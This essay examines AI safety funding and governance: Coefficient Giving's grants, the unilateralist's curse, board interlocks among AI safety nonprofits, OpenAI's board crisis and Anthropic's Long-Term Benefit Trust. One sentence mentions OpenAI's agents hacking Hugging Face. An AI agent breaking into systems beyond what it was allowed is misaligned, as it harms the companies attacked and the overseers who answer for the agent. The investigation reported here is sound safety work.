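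The four grants are also less than a third of the year's planned $1 billion, and the funder picked them as examples. Universities usually receive smaller sums, as Princeton did, so a list of the biggest grants will miss most of them. The evidence for 2025 is even thinner. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, *ERA* and *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* record $4.1 million for a research group, $2.3 million for a fellowship provider and $1.6 million for a shared research centre. All three recipients belong to the field's own infrastructure, as Davis would predict, but their grants make up only about 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety that year.

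So the largest known grants go mainly to groups that developed alongside the funder, but that doesn't make the grants a safety net. Redwood's staff helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and outsiders can judge the quality of that work. Davis doesn't name any better-qualified outsiders whom Coefficient Giving turned down, and his complaint would be stronger if he did. The move from open calls to recruiting founders makes his complaint more plausible for future grants, because staff who search for founders will tend to start with people they know.

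### The case for one large funder

Coefficient Giving's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and Muehlhauser says they see private information about grantees that other funders lack. Lewars accepts that newer funders would choose grants less well at first. He wants Coefficient Giving to have rivals of comparable size, but he doesn't want it to shrink.

He also concedes that two funders sometimes give large sums to the same group without knowing about each other's grants. Having a single funder avoids this, but multiple funders can also avoid it by splitting the bill, as they do on Lightcone Commons, which has finished its first round.

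The hardest objection for Lewars is the unilateralist's curse. When several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs approval from only the most optimistic of them, so adding funders raises the chance that it gets money. This matters in AI safety because some well-meant projects could make the technology more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each funder judges independently, with a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project and a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good one.

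| Arrangement | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 5% | 30% |
| Five funders, any of whom can act alone | 23% | 0.2% |
| Five funders, two of whom must agree | 2% | 3% |

The second row shows both the curse and the main benefit of having more funders, which is that a good project almost always finds a backer. The third row is better than a single funder on both counts. It also fits Lewars's reply that the original paper on the curse recommends sharing information and deferring to the group, and never proposes giving every decision to one person. He adds that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake.

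His other reply is weaker. He expects fewer than fifteen large new funders and thinks that is too few for the curse to do much harm. But if fifteen funders each decide alone, the harmful project in this example gets money 54% of the time. His case therefore depends on funders sharing their assessments and sometimes choosing not to fund a project, which current practice doesn't require. On Lightcone Commons, for example, no funder can veto another's grant.

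The example also assumes that the funders make different mistakes. If they hire from the same circle and trust the same advisers, they will tend to approve and reject the same projects, and five of them will behave more like one. Lewars acknowledges this risk too. Most of AI safety's newer funders draw on the same network for advice, so the field may be getting less of the benefit than one would expect from the number of funders.

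### Too few people to give the money away

More money doesn't necessarily mean more people deciding where it goes. Muehlhauser wrote in May that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At those rates, 10 to 33 people could give away the $1 billion. He said that when the organisation fails to fill a post, the money usually sits in an account for another year. The organisation had often hired fewer people than it planned, and had just extended a deadline because too few had applied.

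Coefficient Giving has coped by letting each person decide more. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The $10 million for Tsimerman's institute went through 12 days after the first conversation. Four grantmakers, two for each grant, recommended the Redwood and Epoch grants, which total $138 million. Lewars doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, but Coefficient Giving is on course to more than double its AI safety giving for the second year running.

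Coefficient Giving's staff shortage comes partly from the kind of grantmaking it prefers. One reader, who had sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving was desperate for staff when SFF's part-timers could move millions of dollars after a month or two of work. Muehlhauser replied that SFF mostly judges applications that come to it, while his own new staff would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders, which takes far more work per dollar. Coefficient Giving could spend faster by reopening its governance call, but on projects that its staff consider less important. Muehlhauser also said that some good groups remain short of money because they are seeking other funders, whose money is scarcer.

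Hiring also affects the blind spots. Muehlhauser said generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university and named four colleagues who had started that way or around graduate school. Another reader replied that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. Lewars expects new foundations to begin by poaching staff from existing ones, which would spread the same judgement across more organisations. He would prefer them to recruit elsewhere, for instance from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. These recruits would know less about AI but would have no obligations to the founding network.

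Small projects are the most likely to go unfunded. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, predicts that Coefficient Giving, Longview and SFF will absorb much of the new money and favour larger grants, repeat grantees and people they already know. The database should help new donors find the projects these funders pass over, but someone will still have to evaluate them.

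## Do the same people run and oversee AI safety nonprofits?

The same people run and oversee AI safety nonprofits only to a limited extent. Among seven of the field's organisations, four people hold senior posts at two of them, and two of these overlaps may already have ended. Shared work histories are more common. People move from the field's main funder to its grantees and from one grantee to the next, so two groups with no director in common can still have leaders who learned the work at the same organisations.

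Boards matter because a nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors (trustees, in a British charity) hire and dismiss the chief executive, and they often choose their own successors. Where they do, outsiders can join only with the existing directors' approval. At Effective Ventures, the charity that houses the Centre for Effective Altruism, the existing trustees vote in new ones, according to the charity's annual accounts (Effective Ventures, 2025).

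### Counting shared directors

Two organisations interlock if they share a director or if a senior executive of one sits on the board of the other. With n organisations there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the density is the share of those pairs that interlock. One director can dominate the result, because someone who sits on four boards links six pairs.

The table below does this for seven organisations, using the most recent list for each. The rows for MIRI and FAR.AI come from their websites, in MIRI's *Team* and *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*. The row for Redwood and much of the row for METR come from Form 990, the annual tax return on which American charities must name their directors, paid or unpaid. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that hosts many AI safety researchers, names its staff online but not its board. Lucidodata's *Constellation Research Center Inc* lists the names on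 its tax return without titles. Eli Rose and Tyler Storlie received no pay in 2024, so they were probably directors. The Centre for Effective Altruism has no row because the trustees of Effective Ventures oversee it.

| Organisation | Directors or trustees | Date of the list |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Blake Borgeson, Edwin Evans, Anna Salamon, Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky | May 2026 |
| Redwood Research | Ammon Bartram, Buck Shlegeris, Nate Thomas | End of 2024 |
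| Constellation | Probably Eli Rose and Tyler Storlie; Nate Thomas was chief executive | 2024 |
| METR | Emma Abele, Adam Gleave | 2024 to 2025 |
| FAR.AI | Sawyer Bernath, Lawrence Chan, Adam Gleave | July 2026 |
| Effective Ventures UK | Patrick Gruban, Lincoln Quirk, Eli Rose | 2026 |
| 80,000 Hours Limited | Alex Lawsen, Konstantin Sietzy, Anna Weldon | May 2025 |

Four people create links:

- Gleave runs FAR.AI and sits on METR's board.
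- Thomas chairs Redwood's board and ran Constellation.
- Rose is a trustee of Effective Ventures UK and appears on Constellation's tax return.
- Weldon is a director of 80,000 Hours and was chief operating officer of the Centre for Effective Altruism when she joined its board.

Seven organisations make 21 pairs, so the density is 19%.

The Thomas link is probably out of date. Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* still describes him as Constellation's chief executive, but the Constellation Institute's staff page names Nicole Ross as interim chief executive, and The Org's *Nate Thomas* calls him a former chief executive who is now an adviser. He may still sit on Constellation's board. If both of Constellation's links have ended, the density falls to 10%, and also excluding chief operating officers would leave only Gleave, or 5%.

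Redwood and Constellation used to be linked by more than a shared director. Constellation began as an office that Redwood ran. People from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Paul Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), often worked there, according to the job notice *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles*. In 2023, Thomas earned $183,333 from Redwood and $91,091 from a related organisation, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The second figure exactly matches his pay on Constellation's own return. A year later, Constellation paid him about $275,000 and Redwood's return showed no pay from related organisations, which suggests that the two had legally separated by then. A shared director can therefore be left over from a split, rather than a sign that two groups are becoming closer.

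Chance alone would produce some links between boards. Suppose each of the seven boards has three members, picked at random from the same pool of N suitable people. Any two boards then share a member with a probability of roughly 9/N, so we would expect about 189/N links across the 21 pairs. A pool of 190 people would give one link on average, and a pool of 45 would give about four. The overlap is therefore about what we would expect if the boards recruited independently from a pool of between 45 and 190 people. That is a small pool for a field expected to receive more than $1.8 billion in philanthropy this year. A better benchmark would be the same grid for another specialist field, such as arms control, where few people know the subject well.

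The choice of organisations also affects the density. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists Gleave on two more boards, those of the Safe AI Forum and the London Initiative for Safe AI. Including both in the table would add five links, all of them his, and raise the density from 19% to 25%. Anyone who builds a sample by following well-connected people from board to board will find a dense network. Adding Apollo Research, BlueDot Impact, the Center for AI Safety or the training programme MATS could raise or lower the density.

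Larger counts are possible, but they require better data than general databases provide. LittleSis, which maps links between powerful people, lists one board member for Effective Ventures, Tasha McCauley, who left in early 2024. AI Watch is more promising. The copy of its code on uithub has a file for each of dozens of organisations, with people's job titles and, for many, their start and end dates. Dates are essential because boards change quickly. FAR.AI's website named Bri Treece as a board member in February 2026 but no longer did by July.

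MIRI has no link to any other organisation in the table, although it is the oldest of them and Yudkowsky chairs its board. MIRI said it made him chair to reflect "the de facto reality" that his views carry a lot of weight in its strategy. A board made up entirely of people from the founding network can still add nothing to a count of interlocks.

### When the funder has a seat

Links between a funder and its grantees matter more than links between two grantees, because a funder can also withdraw its money. Redwood's first board members were Thomas, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy. He was also Redwood's treasurer in 2021 and 2022. Christiano left the board in June 2023 and Karnofsky left that November. Ajeya Cotra, another Open Philanthropy employee, stayed on the board until August 2024.

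These board seats don't seem to have guaranteed money. Contributions to Redwood were $13.9 million in 2021, $12.0 million in 2022 and $9.4 million in 2023, then fell to $9,659 in 2024, when Cotra was on the board for eight months. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year it is promised, so one low year can be misleading. The grant of more than $70 million came in 2026, about two years after Cotra had left, and by then Redwood had a record that a grantmaker could judge without a board seat.

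The sharpest dispute over such seats concerned Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that until recently were the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can (which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity) and several smaller projects. *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* announced that the American board had elected Zach Robinson and Eli Rose in 2023 to join Nicole Ross and Nick Beckstead. Rebecca Kagan had just resigned because she disagreed with the boards' strategy.

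A reader replied that all four were current or former staff of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest donor, and called this "a conflict of interest nightmare". The reader wanted the charity to balance the interests of different groups within effective altruism, and doubted that a board drawn from one group could. Another reader pointed out that many members of the two boards clearly favoured long-term causes, which include AI risk, and none clearly favoured nearer-term ones.

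By a strict count the funder had one of the four seats, because only Rose still worked there. People who have left a grantmaker don't take its orders, and some leave because they disagree with it. But the reader's broader count, which includes former employees, has some merit, since former colleagues are likely to share assumptions and friends. The board was also weaker than its size suggested. Robinson and Ross were staff of the charity and would have had to stand aside from some votes, while Beckstead, who had run the FTX Future Fund, had withdrawn from decisions about FTX. If a decision involved both FTX and the interests of staff, Rose might have been the only trustee able to vote.

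Nathan Young defended the practice in May 2023, in *It is good for EA funders to have seats on boards*. He had thought such seats improper until several people, one of them outside effective altruism, told him that they were normal, particularly in America. A funder with a seat can see where its money goes and ask questions at the time, so it may attach fewer conditions to its grants. For a small charity, one well-informed director could be less of a burden than many reporting requirements.

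This is a good argument for giving a funder one seat on a board of five or more, where the other directors can outvote it, but it gets weaker as the funder's share of the seats grows. A grantmaker who sits on the board owes loyalty to both the charity and the donor, whose interests can differ. For example, the charity may do better with a second large funder, or with a bigger grant than the first funder thinks wise. The donor can accept this conflict for itself because the money is its own. The charity's smaller donors have no such choice, and they may believe they are supporting an independent organisation when it works more like the funder's subsidiary.

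A funder can also influence appointments without a board seat. One commenter recalled that when the Centre for Effective Altruism chose an executive director in 2019, Open Philanthropy's chief executive at the time "provided extensive advice" to the search committee and contributed to its final recommendation. The count of interlocks does not capture this kind of influence, although a single conversation about who should run a charity may matter more than several years of attending its board meetings.

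Both boards changed again in February 2024, as *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* reported. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy left the British board, and Rose moved to it from the American one. Anna Weldon, then Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, joined the American board. Each board therefore lost one Open Philanthropy employee and gained another within weeks. Robinson, previously Open Philanthropy's chief of staff, became head of the Centre for Effective Altruism while continuing to run the American charity.

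A shortage of volunteers explains some of this. Zabel, McCauley and Ross had all wanted to leave about a year earlier, but stayed to help the charity deal with the aftermath of FTX and to give it time to find new trustees. A commenter guessed that suitable people saw the work as "stressful and thankless". If hardly anyone will take an unpaid board seat at a charity in legal trouble, its funder's staff may be the only people who have both the knowledge and a reason to accept.

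But Effective Ventures could have recruited directors from outside the movement. A commenter on *Open board recruitment should be a norm*, an academic with no ties to any EA organisation, argued that outside directors would reduce the appearance of conflicts and bring experience from large traditional nonprofits. In March 2024 the charity appointed Patrick Gruban, a German entrepreneur who had criticised its board and those of other EA organisations the year before, according to *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*. But he wasn't an outsider, because he was also an organiser of the movement in Germany.

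### The break-up of Effective Ventures

Effective Ventures announced in December 2023 that its projects would become independent. Giving What We Can left in August 2024 (*Giving What We Can is now its own legal entity*), and 80,000 Hours (2025) finished leaving the next spring. According to its progress report for 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*, the Centre for Effective Altruism was still part of Effective Ventures and behind schedule in leaving.

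The parent charity has become much smaller. Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation* shows the British charity's income falling from £140.6 million in the year to June 2022 to £12.1 million in the year to June 2025. It employed 109 people in 2024 and 68 a year later. Its three remaining trustees, Rose, Quirk and Gruban, still oversaw spending of £37.5 million in the latest year.

The break-up of Effective Ventures mostly spread legal risk and the power to appoint leaders across separate organisations. Before it, the same two boards oversaw all the projects, so a scandal such as FTX threatened all of them at once. Now the trustees of Effective Ventures can't dismiss the head of 80,000 Hours, and a donor who wants to influence both organisations has to persuade two sets of directors.

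The spin-out did less to change where directors come from. 80,000 Hours set up two legal entities, each with its own board. *80,000 Hours has completed its spin-out and has new boards* lists the three directors of the company that runs its website, podcast and career advice. Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy and had previously managed the advising team at 80,000 Hours. Weldon, who sits on both boards, had moved from Open Philanthropy to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Konstantin Sietzy was a deputy director at the UK AI Security Institute. Open Philanthropy's staff therefore held one of the three seats, a larger share than in 2023, when Rose held one of four on the American board.

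Rose still sits on the British board of Effective Ventures but no longer works for the funder, Coefficient Giving. MATS's *Benjamin Chang* describes Rose as a former programme director for AI safety grants there who is now helping to found an organisation that will study AI strategy. Rose is still part of the network by any sensible definition, but no longer has an employer whose interests could conflict with the charity's in the same way. The new organisation may, however, ask Coefficient Giving for a grant.

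### Where the leaders came from

Careers show more about who runs the field than board seats do. The table lists the leaders of seven organisations and shows whether their earlier careers were mainly in the founding network. It dates METR and Constellation from when they became separate organisations.

| Organisation and starting year | Leader | Earlier career | Mainly in the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
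| MIRI, 2000 | Malo Bourgon | Joined MIRI in 2012, soon after a master's degree in engineering | Yes |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | Zach Robinson | Consulting, a start-up, Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| Redwood Research, 2021 | Buck Shlegeris | MIRI | Yes |
| FAR.AI, 2022 | Adam Gleave | Trading firms, DeepMind, a doctorate at Berkeley | No |
| METR, 2023 | Beth Barnes | DeepMind, OpenAI, ARC | Partly |
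| Constellation, 2023 | Nicole Ross (interim) | GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes |
| Resolution, 2026 | Geoffrey Irving | AI companies, UK AI Security Institute | No |

All three leaders of the organisations founded before 2022 came up through the network, compared with one of the four leaders of the newer ones, or two if Barnes counts. With so few cases, a single change of leader would alter the comparison. This happened at Constellation when someone who had worked for two EA organisations and the movement's main funder replaced Thomas, a physicist and machine learning researcher who had co-founded Redwood.

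The difference may also have more to do with the kind of work each organisation does than with any new openness. FAR.AI, METR and Resolution do technical research, and a founder who has worked at DeepMind or OpenAI knows how large models behave. An organisation that runs conferences for effective altruists has less reason to look for a founder with that experience. Several of the newer organisations also grew out of older ones. Constellation came from Redwood, and METR began as Barnes's project at ARC, under Christiano, according to METR's *Emma Abele*.

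The answer depends heavily on how people are classified, as Gleave's case shows. His career before FAR.AI would make him an outsider. But he now advises the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Timaeus, both well inside the network, and sits on other boards, so he would be one of the network's best-connected members if classified by his current affiliations. He may have joined the network by becoming good at work its members cared about, as one would expect of newcomers to a small field.

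The Center for AI Safety offers better evidence of change. In June 2026 it appointed Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company, as president (*CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*, 2026). The same announcement named Isaac Harris, who served 23 years in the US Navy and advised the secretary of defence on Chinese technology, as head of a new institute in Washington. Later that month the center hired Phil Lau, a former Google executive, to run its operations. Three senior appointments from outside in one month suggest that the center wanted something the network couldn't supply. But the people who made the appointments may not have given up any power, since those who can hire a president can usually dismiss one.

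More junior staff come from a mix of backgrounds. Of the eight people in Constellation's research programmes team, three came through the field's own fellowships, research centres or training programmes, and a fourth had collaborated with the Future of Humanity Institute. The other four came from Tesla, nuclear risk reduction, software start-ups, and management consulting followed by the British government. The finance and operations staff came mostly from ordinary companies. Recruits from outside the field are the best sign that it is opening up, but it will be years before any of these are senior enough to appoint others.

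METR has broadened its funding faster than its hiring. It thanks the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK AI Security Institute, among many others, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Its technical staff nevertheless include Cotra, the former grantmaker and Redwood director, and Ryan Greenblatt, formerly Redwood's chief scientist. These ties do not create an interlock today. But if Redwood and METR agreed about a company's safety, their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two groups whose researchers had never worked together.

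Job histories don't show how many people in the field still think of themselves as effective altruists. Researchers can survey them, but the result depends heavily on who replies. Suppose 40% of the field identifies with the movement, and a survey that circulates mainly on EA forums gets replies from half of those people and a fifth of everyone else. Then 62.5% of respondents would identify with the movement. A low figure could also mislead, because some people who share the movement's ideas avoid its name.

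Government is now part of the same career path. Irving left the UK AI Security Institute to lead Resolution. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded ARC, and sat on Redwood's board. He then joined the US government's AI safety institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior technical adviser. In 2026 he also joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he will recuse himself from all of the center's work on OpenAI and from all of its model evaluations, where his experience is probably most useful.

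## Who now governs Anthropic and OpenAI?

At both companies, most of the people with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive now come from outside the founding network. This is the network's clearest loss of formal power. In November 2023, two of OpenAI's six directors had close ties to effective altruism. All five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would later elect most of Anthropic's board, also had such ties, to varying degrees. The two directors left OpenAI's board within days, and outsiders have since taken most of the seats on the Trust. But Anthropic's co-founders still run the company, and they can overrule the trustees with their employees' votes.

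### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, $30 million over three years. As part of the agreement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. A single year's instalment was more than the Centre for Effective Altruism's 2017 estimate for the whole AI safety field, so the estimate must have left the grant out.

Few grants in the field show as clearly that funders can gain a say in appointments. When Open Philanthropy published the grant, it wrote that it expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela and shared a house with Dario and Paul Christiano, both of whom worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

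Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after the Amodeis and several colleagues had quit the company to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board later that year. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and trustee of Effective Ventures, had been a director since 2018. Open Philanthropy had no right to fill either seat, so by 2023 the network's presence on the board depended on Toner's and McCauley's own backgrounds and convictions.

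### Four votes against Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The vote count only partly supports the many people who blamed effective altruism. A majority required four of the six directors, and two of the six were Altman himself and his ally Greg Brockman. Toner and McCauley therefore needed both of the others, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora, neither of whom had made his career in the network. Three directors had left earlier that year without being replaced, and four votes would not have been enough on a board of nine.

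The directors' motives are still in dispute. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. In its summary of the review, OpenAI added that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. But the company never published the full review, and it released the summary after Altman had won.

The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make employees stay without him. He returned four days after his dismissal, following a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the former US treasury secretary Lawrence Summers joined.

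### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

OpenAI's board grew again in 2024 and 2025. Its new members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who once ran the Gates Foundation; and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. None of them came from the effective altruist or rationalist networks.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, which kept the right to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation also kept the safety committee, which Kolter chairs and which can halt a model's release. On paper, the foundation has more power over OpenAI than the Trust has over Anthropic. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to overrule decisions they had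 helped make.

The network has since regained a seat, when Christiano joined the foundation's board in 2026. He may well influence the other directors on technical questions, but he can't outvote them. Unlike Karnofsky's appointment, his didn't come with a grant.

### How Anthropic's Trust works

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's bid for Twitter to show what this allows. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept such a high offer even if they thought Musk was the wrong person to own the site. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that objection.

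The law lets such directors consider the public interest but normally gives only stockholders the right to elect, remove and sue them. A director who put the public first could lose their seat. Anthropic designed the Trust to change who the directors answer to. It wrote an early version into the documents for its first funding round in 2021 and completed the design in 2023.

The Trust's power over the board comes from Class T, a special class of stock that only the Trust holds. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped with the design, explains that these shares pay no dividends and carry no vote on ordinary stockholder business, but let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to rise with time and with the money Anthropic raised, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic's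 *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, confirms that the Trust's directors "together will constitute a majority" of the board's authorised seats, or four out of seven.

The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms, have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) says they do so "in consultation with" the company. Anthropic must also notify them before it takes certain major steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on LessWrong, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

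The Trust's right to be told about decisions does not let it veto them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, says the Trust can block important decisions. The published terms support this only in that the Trust's directors could vote against such decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, notes that the prospectus expressly denies trustees any authority over strategy or daily management.

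The stockholders elect the other three directors, and the seven co-founders control a majority of the votes through Founder LLC, a company they jointly own. Its single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes, and any four founders can decide how to cast them. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow those of the public stockholders. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats, and the draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September did not yet name the third director, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

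| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Body meant to protect the mission | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Company directors it elects | Four of seven | All |
| Its financial stake | None | About 26% in October 2025 |
| Who chooses its members | Existing trustees, after consulting the company | Existing directors |
| Overlap with the company's board | None | Most of the foundation's directors |

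### From effective altruists to a central banker

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. In 2023 the board's members were Dario and Daniela Amodei, the venture investor Yasmin Razavi and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser.

| Trustee | Time on the Trust | Background | Tie to the founding network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of RAND | Once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute |
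| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of the health charity Evidence Action | GiveWell has recommended its programmes |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Career mainly in the network |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, later head of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Career mainly in the network |
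| Richard Fontaine | Since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | His think tank has received Open Philanthropy grants |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January to August 2026 | President of the Carnegie Endowment, former California Supreme Court justice | None by career |
| Ben Bernanke | Since mid-2026 | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | None by career |
| Christopher Stubbs | Since October 2026 | Harvard physicist and government adviser | None by career |

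(Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's arrival to June. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, gives July. One seat was still empty in October.)

The network's presence on the Trust has shrunk, whether ties to it are defined narrowly or broadly. Trustees with careers mainly in the network have gone from two out of five to none out of four, and those with any past job or grant from it have gone from five out of five to two out of four. One of those two is Fontaine, who qualifies only because of a funder that supports his think tank and many others.

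The original trustees chose the first new ones, but they chose outsiders to the network. Matheny and Christiano had left by 2025, so only Bahl, Shah and Robinson could have chosen Fontaine, and they were probably still involved when the Trust chose Cuéllar. By the time Bernanke joined, Shah was the only original trustee left, alongside Fontaine and Cuéllar. Shah, Fontaine and Bernanke then chose Stubbs. Outsiders have been in the majority since January 2026, and they will fill the next vacancy too.

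Cuéllar's departure is a better reason for doubt. In August he left the Trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Trustees can't own a stake in the company while they serve, but his move shows that they may get a senior job there afterwards. Nothing suggests that this prospect affected his work as a trustee. Requiring former trustees to wait a year or two before joining Anthropic would remove this doubt.

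### Directors whom the Trust chose

| Director | Time on the board | Who elects the seat | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Since the founding | Stockholders | Chief executive and co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei (chair) | Since the founding | Stockholders | President and co-founder |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Until 2024 | Not the Trust | Open Philanthropy, formerly MIRI |
| Yasmin Razavi | On the board in October 2026 | Preferred stockholders, before the share sale | Venture investor |
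| Jay Kreps | 2024 to May 2026 | The Trust | Co-founder of the software company Confluent |
| Reed Hastings | Since 2025 | The Trust | Co-founder of Netflix |
| Chris Liddell | Since 2026 | The Trust | Former official in the first Trump White House |
| Vas Narasimhan | Since April 2026 | The Trust | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis |

All four directors the Trust chose came from business or government. Anthropic credits Bahl and Robinson, trustees with ties to effective altruism, with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings, who have no such ties. Muehlhauser's departure ended a direct link between Anthropic's board and the field's largest funder.

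The four Trust directors in the table could have outvoted the rest of the board for a few weeks at most, because they served together only between Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 and Kreps's resignation in May. On 7 October, loops found that nobody had taken Kreps's place, which left three directors from the Trust and three others, the Amodeis and Razavi. The rules in force before the share sale let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so by leaving the seat empty the Trust had given Dario Amodei the casting vote.

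The Trust's control also affects how Anthropic nominates directors. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because one holder can elect most of the board, and such companies don't need an independent nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes how Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, on the committee. The Trust was set up to make directors less dependent on ordinary corporate pressures, but its control has given an executive a place she might not otherwise have had. The trustees still decide who fills their four board seats.

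### The case that the Trust is weak

The Trust has had sceptics since Anthropic first described it, and many of them belong to the founding network. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concentrates on what stockholders can do to the Trust. A large enough supermajority of them can change it and its powers without the trustees' consent, but Anthropic did not say how large. The lawyers who worked on the design also wrote that the company itself, and groups of long-standing stockholders, can enforce the terms of the Trust. The post says it is unclear what this means. They may be able to go to court if they think the trustees are misusing their position.

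The company's charter contained no way for other stockholders to override the Trust when loops reviewed it in October 2026. Even converting the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the Trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several other classes. Any mechanism for dissolving the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The Trust had apparently also signed a separate voting agreement, which was not public either and could in principle limit its choice of directors. The Trust could therefore have much less freedom than its right to elect a majority of the board implies.

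Before Anthropic published its prospectus, sceptics of the Trust worried mainly about investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Employees vote through Class E stock, which the company created for staff other than the co-founders and which counts only on certain limited matters. Amazon and Google, two of the largest investors, now hold mostly Class N stock, which has no votes except where the law requires them. The people best placed to overrule the trustees therefore now work for the company that the trustees are supposed to check.

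That makes the Trust a weak defence against a mistake that the founders and their staff all support, such as releasing a dangerous model to keep up with a rival. It could still matter if they disagreed. For example, if the Trust's four directors wanted to dismiss the chief executive and half the staff supported them, the founders might not have the votes to stop it.

Mowshowitz also complains that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The list of trustees supports this. Christiano was the only one who had done technical work on alignment, and he left in 2024. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, who know a great deal about drug regulation and government but did not make their careers in AI safety. People who want the founding network to have less power may welcome the change, but the Trust has also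 lost much of its knowledge of the risks it exists to watch. Anthropic could have recruited academic AI safety researchers who had never depended on the network, as OpenAI did with Kolter.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust was an experiment it was "not yet ready" to recommend to others. The company wanted to be able to correct errors in the design, but a Trust that stockholders could easily amend would be useless in a crisis. As a compromise, it required a larger supermajority to override the trustees as their power grew. Anthropic said it didn't expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Their main job was to choose directors who would take extreme risks seriously, for example by checking future models for catastrophic dangers instead of rushing to be first to market.

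This is a reasonable defence of having some way to bypass the Trust, but it doesn't justify keeping the threshold secret. Investors, regulators and the trustees' critics could judge the compromise better if they knew how many votes a bypass required.

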